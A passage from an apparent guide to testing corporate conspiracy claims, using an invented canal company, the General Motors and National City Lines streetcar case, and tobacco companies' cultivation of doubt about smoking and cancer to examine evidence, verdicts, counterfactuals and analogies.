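For the minute, the calculation is (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7), or about 0.9. The second row also shows why a missing document is weak evidence, and it is even weaker if the archive is in poor shape. If Tarrant burned most of its minutes in 1950, the chance of finding the crucial one might be 2% instead of 20%, and an empty search would hardly change the reader's estimate.

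Finding the minute would be a major discovery, but it would raise the chance that the whole story is true from 3% to only about 9%. Even certainty about the motive could not raise it above 10%, because it is still so doubtful that the canals would have survived. A researcher who wants to know whether the popular version is true should therefore spend less time looking for the minute and more time studying the canals' finances.

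Deciding which test a document belongs to takes judgement. Collier illustrates this with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. The knife is a smoking gun if nobody would carry one without planning to injure the horse, but only a straw in the wind if trainers sometimes carry odd knives. Likewise, before treating a line in a company memo such as "we must get rid of these canals" as a confession, a historian needs to know how managers in that trade normally wrote, and what "get rid of" meant to people who bought and sold property.

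Collier also describes looking for side effects. In "Silver Blaze" several sheep have gone lame, and Holmes infers that the trainer had practised on them. The lame sheep are what one would expect if Holmes was right about the trainer's plan, even though they did not cause anything that followed. A plan to kill off canals should also have had side effects. For instance, Tarrant might have turned down a good offer from someone who wanted to keep a canal open, or written conditions into its land sales to stop anyone reopening one.

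As the addendum points out, rival explanations can both be true. Tarrant may have wanted the canals' warehouses and also welcomed the extra demand for lorries. Proving the innocent motive would then not rule out the guilty one, though it would show that the popular version is too simple.

### What the court decided

A conviction makes a story sound proven, so people who retell it often treat the verdict as proof of all of it. Suppose a court convicted a company called Tarrant in 1938 of fixing lorry prices with two competitors. In a 1985 documentary, the narrator says "a court found Tarrant guilty" over scenes of an empty canal. The statement is true, but the scenes imply that the court blamed Tarrant for the canals closing, when it never considered why they closed.

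Testing a story that relies on a verdict means reading the charges and noting which defendants were convicted of each. A court can rule only on the claims that a prosecutor or plaintiff brings. An American jury convicted Al Capone of tax offences in 1931, but that verdict is not evidence of whether he committed the murders people associate with him. Harmful conduct that was legal at the time may never have led to a verdict.

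The standard of proof also matters. An American criminal jury must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt to convict, whereas the plaintiff in most civil cases has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. Jurors who think a company is probably guilty must still acquit it if they have reasonable doubt, so an acquittal does not establish that the accusation was false. When a higher court upholds a conviction, it has usually decided that a reasonable jury could have reached that verdict on the evidence, not that the verdict was correct. A settlement may involve no findings at all.

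The trial record can be more useful to a historian than the verdict. Lawyers in the price-fixing case might have made Tarrant's directors produce their letters about the canals, or questioned them about the purchases under oath. But lawyers collect evidence that helps them win on the charges in front of them, so the record may cover lorry prices at length and contain very little about the canals.

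### The best opponent

The next step is to find the most capable historian who rejects the story and work out which claim they reject. One critic may accept that Tarrant's directors were scheming but argue that the canals were doomed anyway. Another may find no scheme but think the canals could have survived. Both could publish under the title "The Tarrant myth", and readers who saw only the title would think they agreed. The claims that the story's best defender and best critic both accept are probably the safest basis for an argument.

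Reading the critic directly is important because an opponent's summary tends to cover the critic's weakest points. May and colleagues have students practice this with the bombing of Hiroshima. The students read a survey of historians' views on Truman's decision alongside work by historians who disagree about the decision, and judge whether the survey describes the field accurately.

Money from either side can affect this step. Historians have testified as paid experts for both sides in American tobacco lawsuits, and companies commission histories of themselves, sometimes giving the chosen author papers that nobody else may see. Payment is a reason to check whether the historian quoted fairly and what they left out, but not a reason to dismiss the argument, because who paid for the search doesn't change whether a document is genuine. Unpaid historians have interests too, since either exposing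 or debunking a conspiracy can help sell a book.

### Where the company was absent

Canals in the next county may show roughly what would have happened if Tarrant had left its canals alone. Suppose there were forty similar canals there that Tarrant never owned, and 34 of them (85%) closed over the same twenty years, compared with eleven of Tarrant's twelve (92%). At the lower rate, about ten of Tarrant's canals would have closed. On these figures, the company made a difference to roughly one canal, and a reader would have good grounds for putting the decisive effect as low as 10%.

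Such a comparison can mislead if Tarrant's canals differed from the forty others to begin with. Tarrant may have chosen the busiest canals, which had the best chance of lasting, and the comparison would then make the company look more innocent than it was. If it bought failing canals because they were cheap, the comparison would make it look guiltier than it was. A historian can partly correct for this by matching each of Tarrant's canals with one that carried similar traffic in 1933.

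The company's influence may also have reached places where it owned nothing. If Tarrant persuaded the government to spend canal money on roads, all fifty-two canals suffered, and comparing one group with the other would miss the damage. To detect it, the historian would have to compare these canals with those in a country where Tarrant had no influence, or check whether canals everywhere began to decline before the company started lobbying.

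When a company sold the same product everywhere and its competitors behaved the same way, there may be no unaffected place to compare with. In that case, we can't be sure what would have happened otherwise, and any argument that depends on the answer is uncertain too.

### Comparing then with now

Even an accurate story may be a poor guide to the present. Neustadt and May wanted officials to slow down before acting on a comparison. The Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time*, a summary of their method for military planners, explains that the first task is to sort beliefs about the current situation into known, unclear and presumed. The second is to list the similarities and differences between the current situation and the past one.

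Neustadt and May's example is President Truman's response to North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. He thought at once of Japan in Manchuria, Italy in Ethiopia and Germany's takeover of Austria in the 1930s. The differences between Korea and those cases are much easier to see when written down under headings such as local conditions, global security and domestic politics. Yet The New York Review of Books reports that Neustadt and May supported Truman's initial decision to send troops, even though they thought he drew false analogies. There may still be other reasons for a policy after a comparison used to support it has been refuted.

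*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) reports May's rule of thumb that people should keep discussing a comparison until they can name at least three likenesses and three differences. It also describes "Alexander's question", which asks what new evidence would change one's mind. The question is named after a doctor who put it to fellow advisers before the American government's mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. Someone testing a corporate scandal should answer it before reading the records, because afterwards it is tempting to dismiss whatever turned up as unimportant.

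Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) gives reason to doubt that lists are enough. Khong studied how President Johnson's government decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965, and argued that policymakers tend to choose analogies by surface resemblance and keep them despite contrary evidence. Vietnam looked like Korea, with a communist north attacking a non-communist south. George Ball, a senior State Department official, had listed the differences in October 1964. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate, the southern government was stable, and the war began with an open invasion across a border. None of that was true of Vietnam. Johnson's other leading advisers had Ball's list and were not persuaded.

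Another weakness of lists is that they treat all their entries alike, even though some likenesses are irrelevant to the conclusion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, swans and lines are formally alike because "has the same colour as" behaves logically just like "has the same length as". Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of one length do. A likeness can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is as cold as Antarctica is, but cold makes life harder, so life is more likely to have existed on ancient Mars, which was warmer, even though it resembled Antarctica less.

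The philosopher Paul Bartha judges an analogy by two conditions rather than by counting similarities. First, the features the two cases share must be clearly connected, in the old case, to the further feature one wants to infer. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference between the cases that would prevent it.

If a large AI developer bought a small company with an unusual kind of model, a critic might compare the purchase to Tarrant and the canals. Both cases have a rich buyer, a smaller competitor, and customers who fear losing an alternative. Bartha's first condition requires the critic to explain how Tarrant's purchase led to the loss of the alternative, which happened because nobody could afford to dig another canal. The second requires the critic to check whether anything similar holds for the model. If the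 small company has published its methods and its engineers are free to leave, others can rebuild the model and the analogy fails. If the model depended entirely on data that only the small company had, the analogy may hold. The buyer's wealth and arrogance would probably dominate a newspaper column on the subject, but they don't affect the answer.

Another philosopher, John Norton, doubts that any general scheme can certify analogies, and thinks the soundness of each one depends on particular facts about the case. The disagreement hardly matters for testing precedents, because a critic who applies Bartha's conditions also has to find out facts about data and engineers.

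The last check is to try a different comparison. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a weapon and electricity, and described what policymakers are likely to notice when they use each one. He suggests asking which other metaphors someone could have chosen, what the chosen one hides, and what it implies for regulation. The choice can affect policy, though it doesn't dictate it. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which describing crime as a "beast" led people to favour tougher policing, while "virus" moved them towards measures similar to those used in public health. A majority of the "virus" group still preferred law and order, but it was a smaller majority.

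Maas writes that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. Nearly all of his 55 metaphors are for the technology itself, whereas a corporate precedent is a claim about what a company did, and that claim can be false. His question about alternatives still applies once the facts are established. A critic who cites Tarrant should look for a company that bought a competitor and kept it running, although such cases are harder to find because they get less publicity.

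## Did General Motors destroy the American streetcar?

The story of Tarrant and its canals is invented, but it closely follows the accusation that General Motors (GM) scrapped America's streetcars (trams) to sell cars. The accusation is easier to check than most because federal prosecutors took the companies' letters and contracts to court in the 1940s.

### Stock in exchange for contracts

National City Lines (NCL), the company at the centre of the case, bought and ran local transit companies. It grew out of a business that E. Roy Fitzgerald and his brother started in Minnesota in 1920 with two second-hand buses, and it became a holding company in 1936. The fullest account of its later expansion comes from a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. National City Lines, Inc., et al* (1951). By April 1939 NCL owned or controlled 29 local companies in 27 cities. Fitzgerald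 wanted to acquire more in places where streetcars were "no longer practicable", and planned to run buses there instead.

NCL had found it hard to raise money from the public, so it turned to the companies whose products it used. GM and Mack made buses, Firestone made tyres, and Phillips Petroleum and Standard Oil of California sold fuel. Together they put more than $9 million into NCL and two related companies, Pacific City Lines and American City Lines, by buying stock above the market price. In April 1939 NCL wrote to Phillips that Phillips was paying $50 for shares trading at about $40.

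In return, each supplier got a ten-year contract for the local companies' business. According to the federal district court in Chicago, in *United States v. National City Lines, Inc* (1955), GM's contracts covered 85% of the new buses for companies the group already controlled and 42.5% for any it bought later. Mack also had 42.5% of the later business. The group promised to drop competing suppliers as soon as it could and not to buy new equipment that ran on anything except "gas" (petrol). Bianco says the parties changed this clause in the early 1940s to allow diesel. Both versions ruled out new streetcars and new trolleybuses, which run on tyres but draw electricity from overhead wires.

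The Seventh Circuit thought the jury could reasonably infer that NCL had proposed the investment and the suppliers had proposed the exclusive contracts. The suppliers signed separately but kept one another informed. A Firestone manager wrote to Phillips that he had been "hob-nobbing" with Fitzgerald in New York and that "we will probably all benefit by the arrangement".

GM invested in NCL, but neither court described it as the owner. Many accounts get this wrong. CBS News said GM controlled NCL, and even Bianco, who rejects the conspiracy story, calls NCL a GM subsidiary. The confusion may come from Yellow Truck & Coach, a bus maker that GM did control and through which it invested in NCL. An investor with a supply contract can influence which vehicles a transit company buys without deciding which cities lose their streetcars.

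GM came closer to the popular version a few years earlier. In 1932 Yellow authorised $300,000 for a holding company of its own, United Cities Motor Transit. Bianco recounts that it invested in transit companies in Kalamazoo and Saginaw, Michigan, and Springfield, Ohio, replaced their streetcars with buses, and then sold its stakes. So a company that GM controlled did buy into streetcar systems to convert them, but these were small cities and the trial was about something else.

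### What the jury decided

In April 1947 a federal grand jury in California indicted nine companies and seven of their officers and directors on two counts. The first count alleged a conspiracy to gain control of a substantial number of transit companies and to shut competitors out of sales to them. The second alleged a conspiracy to monopolise the sale of buses, fuel and tyres to the companies the group controlled. The case moved to Chicago, where in 1949 a jury acquitted the defendants on the first count and convicted nearly all of them on the second. The court fined GM $5,000 and its treasurer $1. Over about ten years, the suppliers had sold the group goods worth more than $37 million.

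No one was charged under either count with destroying streetcars, so the jury never had to decide whether GM had done so. The conviction is therefore weaker evidence against GM than the popular version implies. The acquittal on the first count also helps GM's defenders less than they would like, because that count combined two accusations, and the Seventh Circuit pointed out that the jury could have acquitted because it found only one of them proven.

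The appeals court upheld the conviction in January 1951, without deciding whether it would itself have convicted the companies. The trial judge had said he might have reached a different result without a jury. The appeals court accepted that the companies may not have meant to break the law, but thought they had clearly meant to keep competitors out.

The government had also brought a civil case to stop the companies from doing the same thing again. NCL settled in December 1954 without admitting anything. The District Court, N.D. Illinois' *Final Judgment* forbade NCL to buy supplies on condition that the supplier bought NCL stock, or to let a supplier restrict the type of vehicle it used. This left NCL free to buy electric vehicles again, about fifteen years after it had agreed not to and long after most cities had lost their streetcars.

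The suppliers continued to contest the case and mostly won. In September 1955 the District Court, N.D. Illinois refused nearly everything the government wanted from them, because they had sold their shares and there was no evidence that they planned to invest again. By then the government had dropped its allegation about control of transit companies. The judge wrote that the conspiracy was "not national in scope" and covered sales to one group of companies. But the judge also wrote that most of the companies NCL took over had used streetcars, and that NCL's practice was to convert them to buses. The District Court, N.D. Illinois' *Final Judgment and Decree* (1955) ended the case that October and cancelled three remaining fuel contracts with Standard Oil.

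### From a supply contract to a murder mystery

The claim that somebody was destroying the streetcar on purpose is older than the prosecution. In 1946 Edwin Quinby, who founded an association that lobbied for electric railways, sent city officials a 24-page pamphlet about who owned NCL, warning them of a deliberate plan to swindle them out of their railways. Slater (1997) says in *General Motors and the Demise of Streetcars* that the story began in 1974, which makes it look more like one man's invention than it was.

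Bradford Snell, an antitrust lawyer, gave the story its modern form. He wrote a report called *American Ground Transport* with a grant from the Stern Fund and then joined the staff of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. In 1974 the subcommittee held hearings on a bill to reorganise concentrated industries, and Snell's report proposed restructuring the vehicle makers, so he had a policy to promote. He blamed GM and National City Lines for destroying more than 100 electric rail systems in 45 cities. In his account, GM planned to replace streetcars with buses so unpleasant that passengers would then buy cars.

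Snell also told the senators that a jury had convicted GM of conspiring to replace electric transport with buses. The verdict actually concerned sales of supplies, and the Seventh Circuit counted 46 transit systems, not 100. The subcommittee circulated his report in an official Senate binding, and its chairman later apologised for giving the impression that the Senate endorsed it. The mayors of San Francisco and Los Angeles supported Snell at the hearings, but neither mentioned that their cities were then parties to a lawsuit against GM.

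George Hilton, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had co-written the main scholarly book that Snell cited, testified against Snell at the same hearings. Slater quotes him calling parts of the report "so completely oversimplified that it is difficult to take seriously". Hilton argued that only impersonal causes such as public preferences and new technology could bring about a change this large, not a monopolist's schemes. This goes too far, since a company can speed up a change that it didn't start. Hilton's specific objections to Snell's facts have held up better than this general rule.

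The Los Angeles Red Cars in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, for example, belonged to the Pacific Electric railway. Slater points out that neither NCL nor any other GM affiliate ever owned Pacific Electric, though NCL's western affiliate took over some local services in the suburbs. The Southern Pacific railroad owned Pacific Electric until 1953, and a public authority closed its last line in 1961. NCL did buy the city's other system, the Los Angeles Railway, in the mid-1940s and replaced many of its streetcars with buses. The film's story fits that railway better, although some of its streetcars were still running when NCL sold it to the public authority.

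The documentary *Taken for a Ride*, which American public television showed in 1996, places the destruction of the rails before the stock purchases that were central to the trial. Bianco quotes its narrator as saying, "Between 1926 and 1936, they methodically destroyed the rails," but GM first invested in Pacific City Lines in 1938 and in NCL in 1939. By the time it aired, reference works had also picked up Snell's version of the verdict. Microsoft's *Bookshelf*, a popular CD-ROM, described GM as "convicted of criminal conspiracy to replace electric transit lines".

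### The decline before National City Lines

Americans took 13.8 billion streetcar rides in 1920, the peak year, and 11.8 billion in 1929, a fall of about 14% before the Depression and before NCL became a holding company. Over the same years, annual bus rides grew from almost nothing to 2.6 billion. Slater, who collected these figures, infers that buses rather than cars caused the streetcar's initial decline, because combined streetcar and bus ridership rose until 1926.

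His own data suggest that cars mattered more than he acknowledges. Urban populations were growing by about 2.5% a year, so if city dwellers had kept using public transport as often as they did in 1920, they would have taken roughly 17.2 billion rides in 1929. They took 14.4 billion by bus and streetcar combined, about a sixth fewer. Over the same period, the number of cars in the country rose from 8.1 million to 23.1 million. People were giving up public transport as well as switching from streetcars to buses. GM was one of the companies selling them cars, and it did not need to sabotage streetcars to do so.

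Small cities gave up their streetcars first. Buses were the only public transport in about 20% of American transit cities by 1929 and in half of them by 1937. Only 39 cities, or 4%, still relied on streetcars alone in 1937, which implies a total of about 975 transit cities. If the total was similar in 1929, nearly 300 cities became bus-only in those eight years. Bianco attributes three of them to GM's holding company. NCL's 45 cities in 1947 would be under 5% of the 1937 total, though the historian Robert Post estimates that the alleged conspiracy reached about 10% of American transit systems. Counting cities gives Jackson, Michigan, the same weight as Los Angeles, so NCL's share of passengers would have been larger than its share of cities.

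Operators also replaced streetcars in places where GM wasn't involved. British operators abandoned 18 tramways by 1930, another 28 from 1931 to 1935, and 11 more before the war. GM owned a vehicle maker in Britain, Vauxhall, but ran no bus companies there. Honolulu began replacing its streetcars in 1933 with buses from Twin Coach, one of GM's competitors, and had none left by 1941. San Francisco, which owned its streetcars, replaced some with buses not made by GM.

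Many German and Swiss cities kept their streetcars, as did Vienna, Melbourne and Toronto, so Slater is wrong to conclude from cases like Britain's that virtually all other countries replaced theirs. The British comparison shows that streetcars could disappear without GM, but they could also survive the arrival of the car and the bus if somebody was willing to pay for them.

Snell treated New York as the turning point and blamed GM for converting the world's largest streetcar network to buses within 18 months. Slater examined 43 of the city's routes. On ten, the Omnibus Corporation, a GM affiliate, replaced streetcars with buses in 1936. Sixteen others had never had streetcars, and four had lost theirs before Omnibus began service. The remaining 13 belonged to operators with no connection to GM.

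Ridership on the ten converted routes rose by 62% in the first year. This counts against Snell's theory that buses drove passengers away, but it doesn't show that people preferred buses to streetcars in general, because new buses had replaced old streetcars. New streetcars might have attracted passengers too.

### Five-cent fares and other people's roads

Streetcar companies operated under franchises, agreements in which a city let them lay track in its streets and imposed duties in return. A typical company had to charge every passenger the same fare, however far they travelled, and ask officials for permission to raise it. It also had to serve some routes that lost money and pave the streets it ran on. These terms made sense for a monopoly with rising income, but they stayed in force after cars and buses ended the monopoly.

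New Jersey's main streetcar company carried a record 362 million passengers in 1920 and still lost money. In October 1921 it asked to raise its fare from seven cents to ten but was allowed only eight. In Los Angeles, officials estimated in 1923 that track, paving, power and depreciation used up four cents of every five-cent fare. When a city ordered repaving, a streetcar company could either pay for a road surface that its competitors would use or take up its rails and buy buses. Many companies switched to buses at this point, or when their rails and wires wore out.

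Bianco describes streetcar companies caught between expensive obligations and falling ridership. By 1935 most electric streetcars in the United States were at least 25 years old, and many franchises required expensive modernisation. Officials assumed that better service would bring back passengers and solve the companies' financial problems. But people were moving to the suburbs and driving to the cinema in the evening, so off-peak ridership kept falling while route miles grew. Companies already deep in debt met their obligations with whatever had the lowest upfront price, usually buses.

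The streetcar companies had earlier helped suppress a competitor themselves. In 1914 drivers in Los Angeles began to carry passengers along streetcar routes for a nickel, or "jitney". By 1915 the country had an estimated 62,000 licensed jitneys, and some streetcar companies had lost half their passengers. The companies demanded regulation, and cities responded by requiring expensive liability bonds and minimum working hours and, in some places, imposing a speed limit of ten miles an hour. Only about 6,000 jitneys were left by the end of 1916. This fits George Stigler's account of capture better than anything in the NCL case, since established firms used rules to remove cheaper newcomers. The fit is imperfect because cities had good reason to want uninsured drivers off the road.

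Slater and Bianco both hold government largely responsible, but for opposite reasons. He thinks cities delayed the adoption of buses by protecting streetcars from competition, while she thinks they burdened the streetcar companies with obligations and gave them too little help. Slater is a Hawaiian businessman who took up the subject when Honolulu was considering a new rail system, and he sits on an advisory board of the libertarian Reason Foundation. Bianco had published an article on Portland, Oregon, the year before, and asked in its title whether a corporate conspiracy or "failure of public policy" was to blame. Both came to the national story with a thesis, but the ridership figures come from trade journals and official statistics, and nobody in the dispute seems to contest them.

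### The case that buses were worse

The economist David St. Clair gave the conspiracy story its most serious academic defence, in an article in 1981 and a book in 1986. He saw that the story makes sense only if the motor bus was inferior to the streetcar. If the bus was better or cheaper, companies would have bought it anyway and GM would have had no need to conspire. He concluded from the economic evidence that buses were inferior, and so broadly supported Snell.

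Bianco accepts that the motor bus was becoming the least popular and least profitable of the three available vehicles. But transit companies generally put streetcars on their busiest routes, trolleybuses on lighter ones and motor buses on the lightest, so buses would have earned less even if they had been the best vehicle for those routes. A streetcar on the same quiet suburban route would have lost more money. Judging which vehicle was better requires comparing them on similar routes.

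The price of the vehicles also mattered. The best new streetcar, the PCC car, cost about $14,000, while a motor bus cost between $1,000 and $10,000 but wore out sooner. Suppose the streetcar lasts twenty years and an $8,000 bus lasts ten. Ignoring interest, the streetcar costs $700 a year and the bus $800. A nearly bankrupt company will still buy the bus, because it needs $6,000 less up front. St. Clair could therefore be right about the long-run economics even if GM didn't need to trick anyone into converting.

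Slater's evidence that buses were cheaper is less decisive than he suggests. He reports that in 1949 San Francisco spent $4.50 an hour to operate a bus, 37% less than the $7.11 it spent to operate a streetcar. But a PCC streetcar had up to 60 seats, and at those rates a streetcar with 60 passengers cost the same per passenger as a bus with 38. The cheaper vehicle therefore depended on how full each one was, and the streetcar did best on busy routes. Slater agrees that this was true in the 1920s but argues that by 1950 the bus was cheaper even on those routes, partly because it had become faster and needed no track.

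The timing of the contracts also counts against GM. Streetcar companies had spent six years on the research that produced the PCC car, which was lighter and much faster than its predecessors. It became available in about 1935, and within four years NCL had promised its suppliers not to buy any. Cities under NCL's control therefore never got a fair comparison of the new streetcar and the new bus, whichever would have proved better.

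A 1998 reply to Slater in the same journal argued that, without GM and its partners, the streetcar would not "have been driven to the verge of extinction by 1968". This claim is more modest than Snell's, because it allows that streetcars might have declined drastically anyway. It is plausible for a few large cities. After NCL took over Baltimore's system in 1948 and began converting it, ridership fell by more than 10% in each of the next three years. However, transit ridership was falling across the country after the war. Neither Slater nor Bianco compares the large cities where NCL owned transit systems with similar cities where it never did, so we can't say how many lines closed because of its ownership.

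### What General Motors wanted

There are three main accounts of GM's purpose. According to the courts, the companies wanted to keep competitors from selling to NCL. According to Snell, GM wanted to ruin public transport so that it could sell cars. The transit analyst David Jones thinks GM wanted to sell diesel buses and used NCL to shut out electric vehicles, a middle position that Bianco largely adopts.

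Jones starts with GM's difficulty selling the diesel bus it introduced in 1936. Transit companies were wary of an engine unproven in city service, and a GM vice-president testified in 1955 that only seven operators were willing to try it in the first year. Jones argues that GM overcame this reluctance by helping to finance a customer that would have to buy its buses. He considers the loss of the streetcars less harmful than one manufacturer's dominance of the diesel bus market and the spread of diesels to routes that trolleybuses could have served more cheaply.

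Jones's account fits poorly with the original clause, which allowed only petrol vehicles and so, read literally, barred NCL from buying the diesels that GM was supposedly trying to sell. Diesels were not permitted until the early 1940s. The contracts of 1938 and 1939 therefore look more like an attempt to sell ordinary buses and fuel, though GM later found the contracts useful for selling diesels. The clause still supports the other half of Jones's argument, that the suppliers wanted to keep electric vehicles out.

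Snell could cite the same clause, but it does little to support his version, because a supplier of petrol or petrol buses would want it whether or not it hoped to sell more cars. Other evidence counts against his version. In the 1930s GM gave its buses stronger bodies, diesel engines and automatic transmissions, which would have made little sense if it wanted to drive passengers away. The suppliers also paid above the market price for NCL's stock and signed ten-year contracts, as one would expect if they wanted a lasting customer. This doesn't rule out that some GM managers noticed that bad bus service might sell cars and were pleased. To show that GM planned it, a historian would need a letter or minutes recording the plan.

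The prosecutors had many of the companies' letters, and those the Seventh Circuit quotes are about stock, exclusive contracts and who else was joining the deal. They don't mention cars, but this counts only slightly against Snell, since the prosecutors were looking for evidence about supplies. The motive behind GM's earlier venture is better documented. According to legal records that Bianco cites, Yellow decided in 1932 to finance conversions itself because it saw no other way to create a market for buses in small cities. The records come from proceedings in which GM was defending itself, but they are hardly flattering, since they show a manufacturer buying into its customers because they would not choose its product on their own.

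| Component claim | The popular version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Act | GM bought the streetcar lines and scrapped them | Partly true. GM helped to finance NCL, which bought transit companies and usually converted them to buses; a GM holding company converted three small cities |
| Knowledge | GM knew that buses would drive passengers away | Unproven. GM probably knew that buses earned less than streetcars, but so did the rest of the industry, which put it down to the quieter routes |
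| Intent | GM wanted to force people into cars | Unsupported. It meant to shut out competing suppliers, and probably electric vehicles as well |
| Effect | GM's scheme ended the American streetcar | False for the country. It probably hastened the end in some of NCL's cities |
| Counterfactual | Without GM, most cities would still have streetcars | Very unlikely. A few more lines might have survived, and more cities might have used trolleybuses |

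The conclusion about what would have happened without NCL and its contracts doesn't extend to whatever else GM and other car makers did. The NCL trial has almost no bearing on whether the car makers also persuaded governments to build roads instead of supporting transit.

### Why the story lasts

Bianco noticed that the conspiracy story tends to return when urban transport is in political trouble. Robert Kennedy, as attorney general, sued GM over its dominance of the bus market in 1962, the year the federal government first acknowledged how much cities depended on mass transit. Snell's report reached the Senate just after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, when drivers were queuing for petrol. *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* and a *60 Minutes* report sympathetic to the story both appeared in 1988, after the Reagan administration had withdrawn support from urban programmes. The pattern is suggestive,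 but American cities have had transport problems in most decades, so a revival at almost any time would have coincided with them.

Her explanation for the pattern comes from Deborah Stone, who treats the conspiracy story as a kind of "control story". In a control story, people believe that a bad situation is beyond anyone's control, like the weather, and then learn that a few people have controlled it all along. This is frightening but also hopeful, because the public can undo what a few people did on purpose. Politicians and campaigners who want money for railways can then present themselves as the heroes who will take back control. Slater complained that Snell's story had helped to win subsidies for public transport, and if he was right, it had the kind of effect that Stone describes.

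The rival explanation is much less useful to a campaigner because it involves paving duties, ageing track and suburban growth, with no single person to blame. Passengers were also partly responsible in this account. Slater found that the public was as determined as the politicians to keep the flat fare, which left the companies short of money to replace their streetcars.

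## What did the tobacco companies know, hide and achieve?

The cigarette makers left a much fuller record than General Motors, where nobody has produced a letter showing that the company planned to push passengers into cars. The Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco, holds 14 million documents that tobacco companies created, and a federal judge spent nine months hearing evidence drawn largely from such files. The files support most of the popular account, but its claim that the companies hid what they knew is much truer of some facts than of others.

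### What scientists published and what the companies believed

Two studies published in medical journals in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found that 96.5% of 605 men with lung cancer had smoked at least moderately heavily, compared with 73.7% of male hospital patients without it. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer to 649 with other diseases. Only two of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Because almost every man smoked, the clearest sign of danger was how rarely non-smokers got the disease.

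The scientists worded their conclusions cautiously. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* quotes Wynder and Graham's view that "excessive and prolonged use of tobacco" seemed to be an important factor, and in 1957 the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, was still blaming "excessive" smoking. Someone who smoked fifteen cigarettes a day could decide that the warning didn't apply to them.

In 1953 Wynder's team reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke on mice caused tumours. That December the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. John W. Hill, president of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, joined them, according to The Disinformation Chronicle's *Transparency and Financial Conflicts of Interest in Science and Medicine*. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), the appeal judgment in a later government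 lawsuit, says they agreed that no company would advertise its cigarettes as safer than a competitor's, or claim that a filter or better tobacco made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". That phrase, from the public relations firm's planning memo, shows that the people involved knew what the accusation was, but not that they believed it.

On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business", denied that anyone had proved cigarettes caused lung cancer, and said they believed their products were not injurious. They also promised to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

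In 1954, a company that only called the link between smoking and lung cancer unproven and asked for more research had a defensible position, because some eminent statisticians also doubted the link. Kessler (2006), the judge who tried the government's lawsuit, found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists had not yet reached a consensus. In her view, the Surgeon General's report of January 1964, which concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, represented a consensus. The case against the companies for the decade before the report therefore depends on what their own people thought.

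Some tobacco company scientists were convinced early of a link between cigarettes and cancer. Reynolds researchers wrote in the 1950s that the presence of cancer-causing compounds in cigarettes was "now well established", and 28 years later the company's advertisements still called the link with disease "an open controversy". In 1958 three scientists from British tobacco companies toured American laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Their report is good evidence because they wrote it for their employers, who had no use for false reassurance. However, the people they met included outside researchers as well as company staff.

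The records contain less evidence of what the companies' presidents believed in the 1950s, but they are damning for later decades. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, president of Philip Morris, denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies, two years after his own head of research had told him otherwise. William Farone, a scientist whom Philip Morris hired in 1976, testified that no colleague in research ever told him smoking didn't cause disease. When he talked to executives, they discussed how to respond to the evidence, not whether it was valid.

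### "Doubt is our product"

In 1969 someone at Brown & Williamson, another large cigarette maker, proposed adding defensive text to the company's advertisements. The proposal contains the most famous sentence in the archives, which begins "Doubt is our product". The writer called doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* gives only an educated guess about who wrote the proposal.

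People often quote the sentence as a confession that the company knew cigarettes caused cancer. But the writer went on to hope that a controversy would give the company a chance to put across "the real facts about smoking and health". The writer may have been cynical, or may have thought the critics were wrong. The memo is close to conclusive evidence that its writer, at least, intended to spread doubt, but only weak evidence of what Brown & Williamson believed about cancer.

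Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, left better evidence of the strategy when he wrote to the institute's president in May 1972. In a passage that SourceWatch reproduces, he said that the industry had relied on a single strategy for nearly twenty years, which included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Unlike the writer at Brown & Williamson, Panzer was describing what the whole industry had already done. He thought the strategy had worked in court and had helped the industry retreat slowly in politics, but that it was losing public opinion.

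### Buying research, witnesses and publicity

In the Frank Statement, the companies promised a research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. It gave grants to university scientists, many of whom did respectable work on the basic biology of cancer. That work had little chance of settling whether smoking caused cancer, but the companies could cite the grants as proof that they were looking for an answer, without any scientist having to lie or even hold an opinion about cigarettes.

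According to the D.C. Circuit, the council's "special projects" were meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits and public statements. Lawyers helped run them and also controlled several separate "special accounts" for research. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used leaked company papers to examine how lawyers helped choose projects that the industry presented to the public as independent science. Using lawyers also had an advantage in court, where a company can often withhold its confidential exchanges with them.

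The Tobacco Institute handled publicity for all the companies, issuing press releases and booklets and running a "College of Tobacco Knowledge" to train people in the industry's arguments. Other experts helped the industry less openly. The marketing professor J. J. Boddewyn put his name to reports on advertising bans in 1983 and 1986 without disclosing his industry ties. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* attributes much of the writing to British American Tobacco. Boddewyn also agreed to testify to a parliamentary committee in New Zealand for $10,000 plus business-class travel.

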